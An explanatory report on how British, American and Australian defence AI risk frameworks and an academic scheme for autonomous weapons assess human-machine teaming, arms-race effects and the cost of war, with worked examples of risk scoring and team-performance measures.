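# How defence AI impact assessments treat human-machine teaming, arms races and the cost of war

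## What a defence AI impact assessment is and what it is asked to judge

A defence AI impact assessment is a structured judgement of the possible good and bad effects of a military AI system, and of who must approve them. Officials make it before the system enters service and revise it while the system is in use. Ministries of defence set out the procedure in their own rules, such as JSP 936 in Britain and the Responsible AI Toolkit in the United States. Military AI ranges from office software to weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. A large class of tools between these two proposes a target and leaves the decision to a person.

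The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the American military, is one such tool. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and greatly speeds up targeting, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). About 50,000 people used it in January 2026, and more than 100,000 did by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the operation against Iran, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

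An analyst at such a screen might see the software mark a vehicle as a likely military target, then accept or reject the mark. An assessor might first want to know whether the analyst and the software work well together. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) recounts a 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a figure for detection accuracy cannot show whether the people and the software together reached a good decision.

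The same screen also matters to people who will never use it. Planners in a rival state can read Stanley's numbers too, and may speed up their own programme. Western analysts already reason this way. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) opens with the warning that militaries must embrace human-machine teaming or risk losing their edge to competitors that do. And if software makes each strike quicker and less demanding of staff, a government may come to use force in disputes it would otherwise have handled without it.

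### The assessment and the checks around it

The international standards body ISO (2025) has published guidance on AI impact assessments for organisations of every kind. The assessor starts at the design stage, examines how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society, and updates the assessment after deployment. This description is broad enough for a ministry to count a war among the effects on society. Defence organisations also run three narrower checks that outsiders easily confuse with an impact assessment.

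One kind of assessment is the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, stresses that Article 36 does not require a technical review of the weapon's efficiency, an ethical review, a policy review of when to use it, or an economic review of costs and benefits. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse, and they can approve it with conditions. Buchan's example is an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far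 less accurately at high speed in bad conditions. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist for its use.

Buchan argues that Article 36 should cover a tool like Maven, although this is not obvious. A "means of warfare" is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Software that proposes targets fits that description even when people make the final decision, while software that maps terrain does not. The United States is not a party to the protocol. As a matter of policy it reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare more generally, so on Buchan's account targeting software could escape review there unless lawyers treat it as an integral part of a weapon. More than 170 states are parties, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. States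 also tend to keep the results secret.

Test and evaluation is the engineering check. Shanahan describes it from experience in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*. He is a retired US Air Force general and was the first director of Project Maven, the programme from which the Maven Smart System grew. Testers run simulations, trials, exercises and limited early deployments until they know the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it performs as intended. They can measure how often the software mislabels a truck in the rain, but testing can't determine how many such errors are acceptable.

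A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated surroundings. Much of the evidence usually comes from tests. The argument covers only the stated use. Engineers writing a safety case for a targeting tool might argue that wrong proposals seldom lead to a strike, but they would have no reason to discuss what a rival's defence ministry buys next year.

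An impact assessment can draw on all of these. It adds a judgement about whether the expected effects, taken together, are worth accepting, and a named official who accepts them.

### How assessors describe a risk

Assessors usually split a risk into its likelihood (how often they expect a harmful event in a given period) and its severity (how bad the event would be). A risk matrix is a table that combines the two into a single rating. Likelihood might run from "rare" to "frequent" along one side, and severity from "minor" to "catastrophic" along the other. The assessor reads the rating, such as "medium", from the cell where the two meet.

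Residual risk is the risk that remains once the planned safeguards are in place and working, so it depends on how well they work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool proposes 300 targets a day and one in a hundred is wrong, which makes three wrong proposals a day. If the analysts who check the proposals catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, about one gets through every three days. If they catch only half, three get through every two days. The residual risk is then five times as high, even though the software is the same.

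Analysts might catch fewer errors than the plan assumes, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite fault, rejecting good output, is also harmful, because a tool can't protect anyone if nobody trusts it. A ministry wants calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. The same tool may deserve a lot of trust with tanks in open desert and very little with pickup trucks in a town.

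Likelihood also depends on how much people use the system. Maven's number of users doubled between January and September 2026. An assessor who had estimated errors per month in January would have needed to redo the estimate by autumn, even if the error rate per proposal had stayed the same. This is a strong reason to repeat an assessment while a system is in use.

### People, machines and who is in control

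Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that advises the person who takes the decision. Buchan contrasts such systems with decision-making systems, which can decide and act after deployment without further human input. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an analyst who has seconds to approve each proposal may add little to the decision. This is why the debate about military AI relies so much on the idea of meaningful human control, which means enough human understanding, and enough power to intervene, for people to be accountable for what a system does.

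American policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Shanahan defends the directive, taken together with other rules, against critics who find that wording too vague. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that the meaning of "human in the loop" is shifting in practice, from hands-on remote control to a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the machine is doing or why. For an assessor, then, the presence of a human in a diagram is weak evidence of control, and it matters more whether that person has time, information and a real chance to refuse.

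A human-machine team, broadly defined, is people and an AI system sharing a task, but writers disagree about how broad the definition should be. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, require a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator sends a drone into contested airspace under certain rules, the drone classifies what it finds, and the classification changes what the operator does next. An artillery piece and its crew don't meet this definition, because the gun generates no information or behaviour of its own for the crew to take into account. Kaushal and colleagues mostly use "teaming" for tasks in physical space and "collaboration" for mental work such as planning, though they expect advanced applications to mix the two. The Atlantic Council also counts work with software that has no physical form as teaming,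 and gives Project Maven as an example.

The broad sense suits impact assessment better, because a person can wrongly accept a bad output whether or not the system includes a robot. Kaushal and colleagues also say that teams can outperform both humans and machines working alone. This is called synergy, and an assessor should expect evidence of it for each team, because a team can meet the definition without achieving it.

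### Effects inside a project and effects between states

Project managers can test how well a human-machine team works. They can watch analysts at work, log their mistakes, change the display or the training, and measure again. They cannot run a trial to find out whether a system will fuel an arms race or lower the cost of war, because those effects depend on decisions by other governments or a ministry's own political leaders, who respond to what they know or guess about a whole arsenal.

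An arms race is a build-up in which rivals enlarge or improve their forces in response to one another. The security dilemma is one explanation of how an arms race can start between states that do not want war. One state takes a step to make itself safer, its neighbour cannot be sure the step is defensive and takes one of its own, and both may end up less secure than before. Race dynamics is a slightly wider term for how each state's military AI effort leads rivals to increase or hurry theirs. Hurrying an effort is different from increasing it, because a state can field a system earlier than its testers would like without spending more than before.

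Effects such as arms races fit badly into a risk matrix, which is built around events like a strike on the wrong vehicle. An arms race develops gradually and has many contributors. An assessor could honestly rate one targeting tool's contribution as negligible, and the assessors of the next fifty tools, in several countries, could do the same without anyone rating the combined effect.

The cost of conflict is what a state expects to lose by fighting, in lives, money and political support. The threshold for force is the point at which a government prefers force to its alternatives. Other things being equal, a lower cost should lower the threshold. But the opponent may respond by offering more to avoid a fight, a possibility that the bargaining model of war treats formally. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, which a government may not have intended when it chose a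 small operation with low expected losses.

Defence ministries do give these subjects some attention. Australia's Department of Defence funded a research project, led by Toni Erskine, on AI in state-level decisions to resort to force, and the Australian National University (2025) published the project's policy recommendations. But funding research is very different from examining these subjects for a particular system before fielding it.

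### When lowering the cost of war is the aim

Kaushal and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit organisation. They want the American and British militaries to use human-machine teaming to show that they can lower the human, economic and political cost of war for their own countries and raise it for their adversaries. They argue that this would help deter war. An opponent may believe that Western states lack resolve in distant wars and will withdraw after enough casualties. If machines visibly take over much of the danger, the opponent has less reason to expect a withdrawal and so less reason to start a war.

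Kaushal and colleagues describe two further effects, which they count as advantages. Commanders could attempt manoeuvres they previously found unacceptable, because most of the losses would be machines. Uncrewed aircraft could gather intelligence more aggressively in peacetime, since losing one may cause less diplomatic trouble than losing a pilot.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues start from almost the same mechanism but fear the result. They argue that when autonomous weapons replace soldiers, the aggressor loses fewer people, which makes offensive war politically easier. A strong state then faces less opposition at home when it attacks a weak one, and major powers find it easier to begin small conflicts that may grow. They think better engineering would not help, because the effect gets worse as the weapons become more capable. Total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.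 If machines halved the deaths per war but the number of wars more than doubled, more people would die. Both papers expect weaker opponents who cannot reach soldiers on the battlefield to turn to methods such as assassination.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend human-machine teaming as a remedy, but they mean something different by it from Kaushal and colleagues. They want a significant human presence on the battlefield, so that an aggressor still has something to lose, whereas Kaushal and colleagues want teams that move the danger from people to machines. Because "teaming" covers both arrangements, an assessor interested in the cost of war needs to know where the people in the team are and what could happen to them.

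Both papers reason from incentives and do not measure how often governments use force. Shanahan rejects the premise, writing that, with few if any exceptions, AI by itself will not make conflict more or less likely, but he offers no evidence for this either. It is also unclear how far an argument about weapons that replace soldiers applies to Maven, which saves staff time and speeds up targeting but does not itself replace soldiers at the front. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, thinks decision-support systems could also change the thresholds of warfare by altering how people make calculations about violence and targeting.

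Existing procedures tend to record only the favourable half of this. Shanahan explains that before deployment, American commanders weigh "risk to mission", which covers success and its costs, and "risk to force", which covers harm to American and allied personnel. A machine that keeps soldiers out of danger reduces the second and may well reduce the first. Neither covers whether their government will then fight more often. An assessor who wanted to add that would need to settle which of these effects anyone can judge for a single system, who could judge them, and what they would measure. The project team has the analysts, the software and the error logs, but it is mostly intelligence officers, diplomats and political scientists who know how a rival reads a new capability or what holds a cabinet back from using force.

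## How defence frameworks rate the risk of an AI system

Defence organisations in Britain, the United States and Australia have each published a method for project teams to rate the risk of an AI system, and four academics have proposed another for autonomous weapons. The methods differ considerably in their legal force and in how they calculate ratings. All four cover the human-machine team in some way. Only the American material has a direct question about effects on other nations, and none of the four has a workable way to score an arms race or a lower cost of war.

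### Britain: the rating decides who approves

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). JSP 936 binds everyone in the MOD who develops or uses AI, from researchers to end users. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

A project team assesses ethical risk at the start and again whenever a change of scope or output alters the overall risk. It identifies everyone the system could affect, including military personnel, civilians and the targets of military action, and judges the effect on each group. It then combines impact and likelihood into a rating of minor, moderate, major, severe or critical. Minor and moderate cases stay within the organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate them further down. Major cases go to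 a department-wide body such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee. The highest-rated cases go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

The rating uses residual risk, so assessors assume that the safeguards are, in the MOD's words, "working as intended". This is a big assumption for a referral rule. If the main safeguard on a targeting tool is an analyst who checks each proposal, the team can fairly rate the residual risk as moderate, and the case need never leave the service that wants the tool. Outsiders are the most likely to question whether the human-machine team makes that check effective, but they may never see the case. The MOD does single out AI in "kinetic effects" (roughly, weapons) and novel or contentious uses for special attention. But staff must refer cases to its AI policy unit only where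 the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department, so a case with a low rating can still stay within the service.

### What the British rules ask about teams and about rivals

Human-machine teaming has its own chapter. Every project must analyse how it divides functions between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must show that there is no accountability gap, meaning that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Users must take part in development and testing, including after engineers retrain the AI. The MOD also calls it essential that training include rare and difficult situations that strain the team and force it back to older ways of working, so that users learn how much to trust the system. For software that advises an operator, project teams should identify alternative sources of information to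 help show how much the AI influences the decision.

These are good questions, but the MOD gives little help with answering them. Military projects must follow the human factors process in another publication, JSP 912. The MOD concedes in a footnote that neither JSP 912 nor its accompanying standard and guides specifically address AI. Researchers have measures of trust and workload, but the directive leaves each project to write its own acceptance criteria.

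A project does not have to show synergy either. If the performance targets for an existing approach are still acceptable, the MOD suggests that the new system may only need to be "Globally At Least Equivalent". In an invented example, analysts alone identify 80% of vehicles correctly, the software alone 95%, and the two together 88%. The team meets the benchmark because it outperforms the analysts alone, although the software would be more accurate without them.

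On relations between states there is almost nothing. No question in the directive concerns how a rival government might react, whether a system feeds an arms race, or whether it makes force a cheaper option. A few provisions come near:

- Teams should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs "any wider negative impacts", given the information available. A determined assessor could read a war into this phrase.
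- Risk analyses should cover the reasonably predictable behaviour of "entities with which the AI interacts", in hostile as well as friendly surroundings. This fits an enemy who tries to jam or deceive the system. A foreign ministry of defence that orders more drones after reading about the system does not interact with it.
- Teams should consider a set of human security factors, one of which is political. That factor concerns democratic values and freedom from repression.

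The ministry also has more detailed question sets for internal use, which may go further.

A principle in the cover note helps explain the omission. The MOD holds that whether a system complies with its ethics depends on how the system does its job, not on the job alone. This is reasonable for harm to civilians, since two tools with the same purpose can differ greatly in how well they avoid it. For effects between states, the principle is nearly the wrong way round, because rivals respond to what a system can do. Better engineering also does not help with the cost of fighting, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued.

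### British practice since 2024

The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises how its component organisations have applied the directive. Seventeen of them, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. The MOD says implementation is at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations have introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and every statement listed a shortage of qualified and experienced staff as the biggest challenge. Organisations balance speed against safeguards by managing risks "at the lowest appropriate level" and requiring senior or ministerial sign-off for novel, contentious or higher-risk uses.

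This is the MOD's summary of its own officers' statements. It does not say how many systems received each rating or how many a reviewer turned down, so outsiders cannot tell whether the referral system has ever stopped anything. The MOD also excludes the "wider impacts of AI adoption" from the report and says it pursues related strategic questions through international dialogue, including at the United Nations.

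Critics outside the ministry want more safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and for transparency about implementation. They count Britain among many countries "racing to invest in military AI" and put its planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, objects to secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he also criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. If he is right, this failure weakens the risk ratings too, because an assessor can't estimate how often a targeting tool will contribute to civilian deaths without a record of how often strikes have caused them.

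The MOD undertook to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

### The American guide and its arithmetic

The US Department of Defense (DoD) includes a points system in its Responsible AI Toolkit, as part of the *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. The guide is voluntary, and DoD states that its questions are not criteria for approving or stopping a system. Its publication is therefore no evidence that programme offices apply it, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy is another reason to check whether they do.

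Assessors sort each risk under one of six factors: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability (STOPES). "Operational" includes human-machine interaction and its feedback loop, while "political" includes international relations, government policy, legislation and the political climate. An assessor could therefore record the risk that rivals speed up their own programme under "political". No factor obviously covers the cost of war, though it might fit under "political climate".

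For each risk, the assessor chooses a consequence (minor, modest, major or extreme, as the assessors have defined them beforehand) and a probability band ("very unlikely" up to about 20%, "unlikely" from 21% to 50%, "likely" from 51% to 80%, and "very likely" above that). A table converts each pair into a score. In DoD's example, a risk with extreme consequences drops from 12 to 4 when a safeguard makes it very unlikely instead of likely. Both scores are consistent with a table that multiplies two scales running from 1 to 4. The assessor adds up the scores within each factor, so three technological risks of 1, 3 and 3 total 7. The assessor then decides whether to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid each risk, and scores everything again to get the residual risk.

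Decision makers set their own limits, and if a system exceeds them, the decision to field it should go to a higher level. In DoD's example, every risk must be below 6, every factor sum must be below 30, and there must be no risk of human or environmental harm. No weapon could meet the last condition, so a weapons programme would have to replace it.

The guide also has a calculation for risk that passes from one AI system to another. Suppose a targeting model relies on the output of a mapping model. The assessor expresses the strength of the dependency as a percentage, multiplies each of the mapping model's factor sums by it, and adds each result to the targeting model's corresponding sum. If the mapping model has a social sum of 7 and the dependency strength is 30%, the targeting model's social sum rises by 7 × 0.30 = 2.1. If two systems depend on each other, the assessor does this in both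 directions, and the percentages can differ.

In an arms race, each state's system adds to the danger of the other's, but the calculation covers dependencies, which DoD defines as one capability requiring another to perform its function. A rival's drone can fly without American software. Its builders may have hurried because of that software, but the calculation includes no percentage for this effect.

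Another part of the toolkit, DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, does raise the subject. It lists questions about responsible AI (RAI) for each stage of a project. When teams identify risks, DoD asks whether they have "considered impacts to other nations, allies, and partners" and whether any treaties need review. It also tells them to consider second- and third-order effects, and harm to political and economic structures. A conscientious team would have to think about rivals here. But a team could say it had "considered" these impacts after a five-minute conversation, and the question doesn't come with a list of evidence to gather or offices to consult.

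The questions on teaming are easier to act on. DoD asks which automated decisions will require human approval and whether the team has clearly divided responsibilities between the system and the person, including where they overlap. It also asks how the team will measure whether its safeguards reduce the mental load on users and commanders.

### Scoring a rival's reaction

Suppose an assessor answers the question about other nations by entering "rivals speed up their own programme" as a political risk. A race could end in war, so the consequence is extreme. The risk scores 4 if the assessor thinks it very unlikely, which is within the example limit of 6, but on the multiplying pattern it should score 8 and exceed the limit if the assessor thinks it unlikely.

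So the result depends on whether the probability is above or below about 20%, and the assessor has no data to determine which. A team that wants its system approved will choose "very unlikely", and a reviewer who disagrees will have no better evidence.

It's also unclear what the probability refers to. Many states are already investing heavily in military AI, so the chance that some rival will speed up is close to 100%. An assessor presumably wants the chance that a rival speeds up because of this system, which could be below 1% for a single targeting tool. If so, the correct score is 4. This is the lowest score that an extreme consequence can have, so a chance of one in a thousand gets the same score as a chance of one in five.

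The limit on factor sums gives only weak protection against many small risks adding up. Seven political risks that are each "very unlikely" but have extreme consequences have scores that add up to 28, which is within the limit. If each independently has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is $1 - 0.9^7$, or about 52%. At 20% each, it is 79%.

An assessor can make a failing risk pass by splitting it. "A rival speeds up", at 28%, scores 8. If the assessor lists two rivals separately, at 15% each, each entry scores only 4, though the chance that at least one of them speeds up is still about 28% ($1 - 0.85^2$). This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the guide has no rule for how finely to divide a risk.

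### Australia's workshop method

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. The report does not represent an official position of the Australian Department of Defence. The organisers developed three tools from the workshop, and these were under internal review when the report was published.

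The first tool is a checklist. The team describes the military context, the types of decision the AI will support, how the AI works with its human operators, and how the design guards against misuse. It also names its ethical frameworks, brings in experts and tests the system. The third tool is a legal and ethical assurance plan for larger programmes whose ethical risk passes a threshold. The contractor covers much the same ground in it, but in more detail.

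The second tool, which Devitt and colleagues call a risk matrix, is really a register, with a row for each activity and columns for the ethical issue, the action, the timeline and the person responsible. The risk column gives the estimated risk "to the project objectives" if the team does nothing. In the completed example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the risk is high, and the expected outcome is a lower risk to the project, for instance through more support from stakeholders. An arms race would barely count as a risk on this basis, because it doesn't threaten a project's objectives and may well increase its budget.

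Workshop participants went further than the tools in discussing human factors. They worried about automation bias, and about users who see a new system work reliably and never learn its limits. They expected people to lose skills through long reliance on automation. They also accepted that adding a person does not always improve a decision, as with defences that must react faster than any human can. Some questioned whether an AI can estimate its own limits well enough for a reported confidence of, say, 65% to be useful. Devitt and colleagues conclude that only experiments and use in the field can settle what information people need for calibrated trust.

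De-escalation was one of the workshop's twenty topics, and it brings the Australian method closer to considering the cost of war than the British directive. Participants felt that AI and uncrewed systems might help to calm a conflict. Devitt and colleagues give an example from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump said that he had called off a retaliatory strike because it would probably have killed 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. They add that the decision may not have happened as he described it, and that shooting down a drone can still provoke retaliation. But Devitt and colleagues say less about how drones could escalate a conflict. With no crew at risk, a military might fly drones more boldly, as Kaushal and colleagues expect, and its opponent might be quicker to shoot. A team could choose de-escalation as a topic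 for its register, though the checklist doesn't require it.

The list of decision types that accompanies the checklist includes the example of a prime minister and council deciding whether to escalate a war. A team that built advisory software for a cabinet would therefore have to declare that purpose. The makers of a targeting tool would declare targeting, but not any influence the tool had on the cabinet by making strikes cheaper.

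In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether the military AI arms race is as critical and inevitable as people often describe it and, if it is, what that would permit Australian policymakers to do. The 2020 tools include no such question for project teams.

### A scheme for autonomous weapons

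Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, write for international regulators, and they adapt their scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. They break the size of a risk into four parts. Consider a drone that selects its own targets near a town:

- **Hazard** is the source of possible harm. It grows with the drone's autonomy, its payload (a cluster munition is worse than a warhead with a small blast) and the length of missions far from any operator.
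- **Exposure** is whatever lies within reach, such as residents, nearby troops and a power station.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes them easier to harm. Some residents cannot leave, and some soldiers lack training or rely on the drone too much.
- **Response** covers the measures that reduce the risk, such as a geographical limit on where the drone can fly, a remote off switch and outside audits.

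This list splits human-machine teaming across several categories. Over-reliance appears as a vulnerability, an operator's poor awareness of the situation as a hazard, and a sensible division of functions between person and machine as a response. An assessor could fill in all of these without evaluating how well the team performs as a whole.

The assessor then rates severity and likelihood, and reads the result from a five-by-five matrix, which Blanchard and colleagues offer as an initial framework:

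| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | low | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Serious | negligible | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Moderate | negligible | low | high | high | high |
| Light | negligible | negligible | low | high | high |
| Minimal | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible |

The most useful feature is an adjustment for weak knowledge, taken from the risk analyst Terje Aven. The assessor rates the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, based on the data, the soundness of the assumptions and the agreement among experts. An event in the lowest probability band can then count the same as an event in the next band up, if the knowledge behind the first is weak and the knowledge behind the second is strong.

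If a rival's reaction could cause a "major" harm with a probability below 20%, the risk initially rates as low. Knowledge of how rivals will react is weak, so the assessor moves one column to the right and the rating becomes high. This adjustment counts missing data against the system, whereas the American guide lets a team benefit from it. But knowledge about rivals is weak for every system, so anything that an assessor called serious or major would rate as high. The rating would then depend entirely on the judgement of severity, for which the evidence is no better.

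Blanchard and colleagues treat geopolitical tension as an "extrinsic" risk that acts on a weapon, because political pressure might lead a state to deploy it before testing is complete. They do not use the matrix to score the weapon's effect on geopolitical tension.

Some of that effect could enter at a later step, when regulators decide how much risk the international community will tolerate. Blanchard and colleagues note that worries about global stability and arms proliferation shape this tolerance. To weigh principles against interests they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

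$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \cdot W_x}{C_y \cdot W_y}$$

Here $I_x$ is how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and $C_y$ is how much the competing interest matters in the case at hand. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the weights the community gives to the principle and the interest in the abstract. A high result favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues do not assign numbers, because nobody agrees on any, but invented ones can illustrate the formula. If the weights are equal and $I_x$ is 4, the result is 2 when $C_y$ is 2 and 0.25 when $C_y$ is 16.

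The examples given of the competing interest are national security and strategic deterrence. If a weapon deters rivals more strongly, the denominator therefore grows and the formula becomes more lenient, but the formula has no separate term for how rivals respond. The example principles (distinction, proportionality, necessity and precautions in attack) all limit how forces fight and do not cover how readily a government starts fighting.

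### Known faults of risk matrices

Risk analysts have criticised matrices for years. Blanchard and colleagues cite several of these critics, including Louis Anthony Cox, who wrote the 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. They accept that the tool needs refinement.

One fault is that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose "major" means 100 deaths and "moderate" means 20. In the matrix above, a 19% chance of the major event rates as low, and a 45% chance of the moderate event rates as high. But the expected toll is 19 deaths for the first and 9 for the second.

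Another problem is that the top row has no upper limit. A strike that kills a hundred people and a war between nuclear powers can both count as "major", and at a 10% probability both would rate as low risk. An open-ended top row is tolerable for factory accidents, whose worst case has a known size, but it suits escalation poorly because the rare outcomes may account for most of the expected harm.

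Assessors also disagree. Blanchard and colleagues worry that different regulators, or the same regulator in different years, could rate similar weapons differently, and that developers would then see the ratings as arbitrary.

They mention several repairs. Regulators could replace sharp categories with fuzzy ones, which allow an event to be partly "likely" and partly "unlikely", use continuous scales with bands to show the uncertainty, or state how strong the background knowledge is, so that readers can see what a rating is based on. The first two would make the jump at 20% less abrupt, and continuous scales would also reduce ranking errors. Stating the background knowledge makes a guess easier to recognise. But repairs of this kind don't supply data on how rivals react.

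### Why a project form misses effects between states

Even with a better scale, all four frameworks would still rate one system, or one use of it, at a time. This works for harm that a single system causes, such as a mistaken strike, but works badly for harm that builds up as many systems each add a little.

If 50 projects each raise the yearly chance of a serious crisis by 0.2 percentage points, together they raise it by 10 points, even though each team was right to call its own share negligible. The shares may also be unequal, since a rival might ignore the first 40 projects and react to the 41st, even though that project's assessors had no more reason for concern than the others.

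Climate policy has a similar problem, because no single power station changes the climate. Governments respond by setting national totals for emissions and dividing them up. Blanchard and colleagues took the four determinants of risk from climate research, but their scheme has no equivalent of a national total.

A second reason is that the frameworks count military advantage as a benefit but not as a source of harm. The MOD wants AI to preserve Britain's "military edge", and Devitt and colleagues list removing people from danger, cutting costs and gaining an asymmetric advantage among the benefits of AI. These are often good reasons to build a system, but they are also the features most likely to alarm a rival or make a cabinet readier to use force. The frameworks therefore credit a more capable system with greater benefits without recording these risks as harms.

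Assessors who rate residual risk assume that the project can reduce the risk, for example by adding a human check or more testing. These safeguards don't help with a rival's reaction to the system, and a rival may find a well-tested system more threatening than a poor one. Advance notice, inspections or agreed limits on numbers might reassure the rival, but a project manager doesn't have the authority to arrange them.

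There is a reasonable argument for keeping the scoring of arms races out of project forms. When engineers cannot answer a question, teams tend to copy a standard paragraph from one form to the next, and cabinets and foreign ministries exist to weigh such matters. But the argument depends on somebody else assessing the risk and passing the result to the people who approve systems, and neither the MOD's directive nor DoD's guide includes such a step.

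The annual statements of AI ethical assurance that the boards of Britain's defence organisations send to the Second Permanent Under Secretary are a natural place to assess how defence AI affects arms races. They cover an organisation's AI work as a whole, but currently deal with governance, skills and compliance. American officials once had to send Congress arms control impact statements, which described how major weapons programmes would affect arms control, so there is at least one precedent for assessing such effects above the level of a single project.

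## How the performance of a human-machine team is measured

JSP 936 leaves each British project to write its own acceptance criteria for the human-machine team. Projects can choose from the measures of workload, awareness and error that psychologists and engineers have used in cockpits and control rooms for decades, and from those in many newer experiments on people who take advice from an AI. But nearly all of these measures describe one operator at one screen, and some improve when the operator stops checking the machine.

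### The person, the machine and the two together

Testers need three results on the same task: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these results to define augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, and synergy, where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) similarly advises commanders to ask what the human-machine team can and cannot do "as a single system".

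A ministry can have good reasons to settle for augmentation. Policy may require a person to approve every target, which rules out using the AI alone. A person may also prevent a few very serious errors even if the AI is more accurate on average. Testers should still run the AI alone, because otherwise they can't tell whether adding a person improves or worsens its performance. Most researchers leave this test out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results that compare a team with a person alone, and only 171 of them include a result for the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan, Vaccaro thinks organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. MIT Sloan describes randomised experiments comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the team as a remedy.

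Researchers usually report the difference as Hedges' g, a standardised effect size that lets them compare experiments with different scoring. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ is the team's average score, $\bar{x}_2$ is the average score it must beat, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of participants. To show augmentation, the team must beat the person alone, and to show synergy, it must beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

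Suppose 20 analysts with an AI average 87% and 20 without it average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then g is about 0.69 for augmentation. If the AI alone scores 90% with a similar spread, g is about −0.29 for synergy. The team therefore does clearly better than the analysts alone but modestly worse than the AI alone, so its measured success depends on the baseline.

The size of g also depends on how much the participants differ. If the analysts had similar training and the standard deviation were only 5 points, g for augmentation would double to about 1.37, but the gain would still be seven percentage points. An assessor who receives only the effect size should ask for the raw scores. The *AutoAnalysis* paper adds that standardising a gain in speed and a gain in accuracy doesn't make them equivalent for practical decisions.

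### An analyst, an AI and 1,000 images

Suppose an analyst and an AI each judge whether 1,000 images contain a military vehicle. Working alone, the analyst gets 800 right and the AI gets 900 right, but they make different mistakes:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Analyst wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

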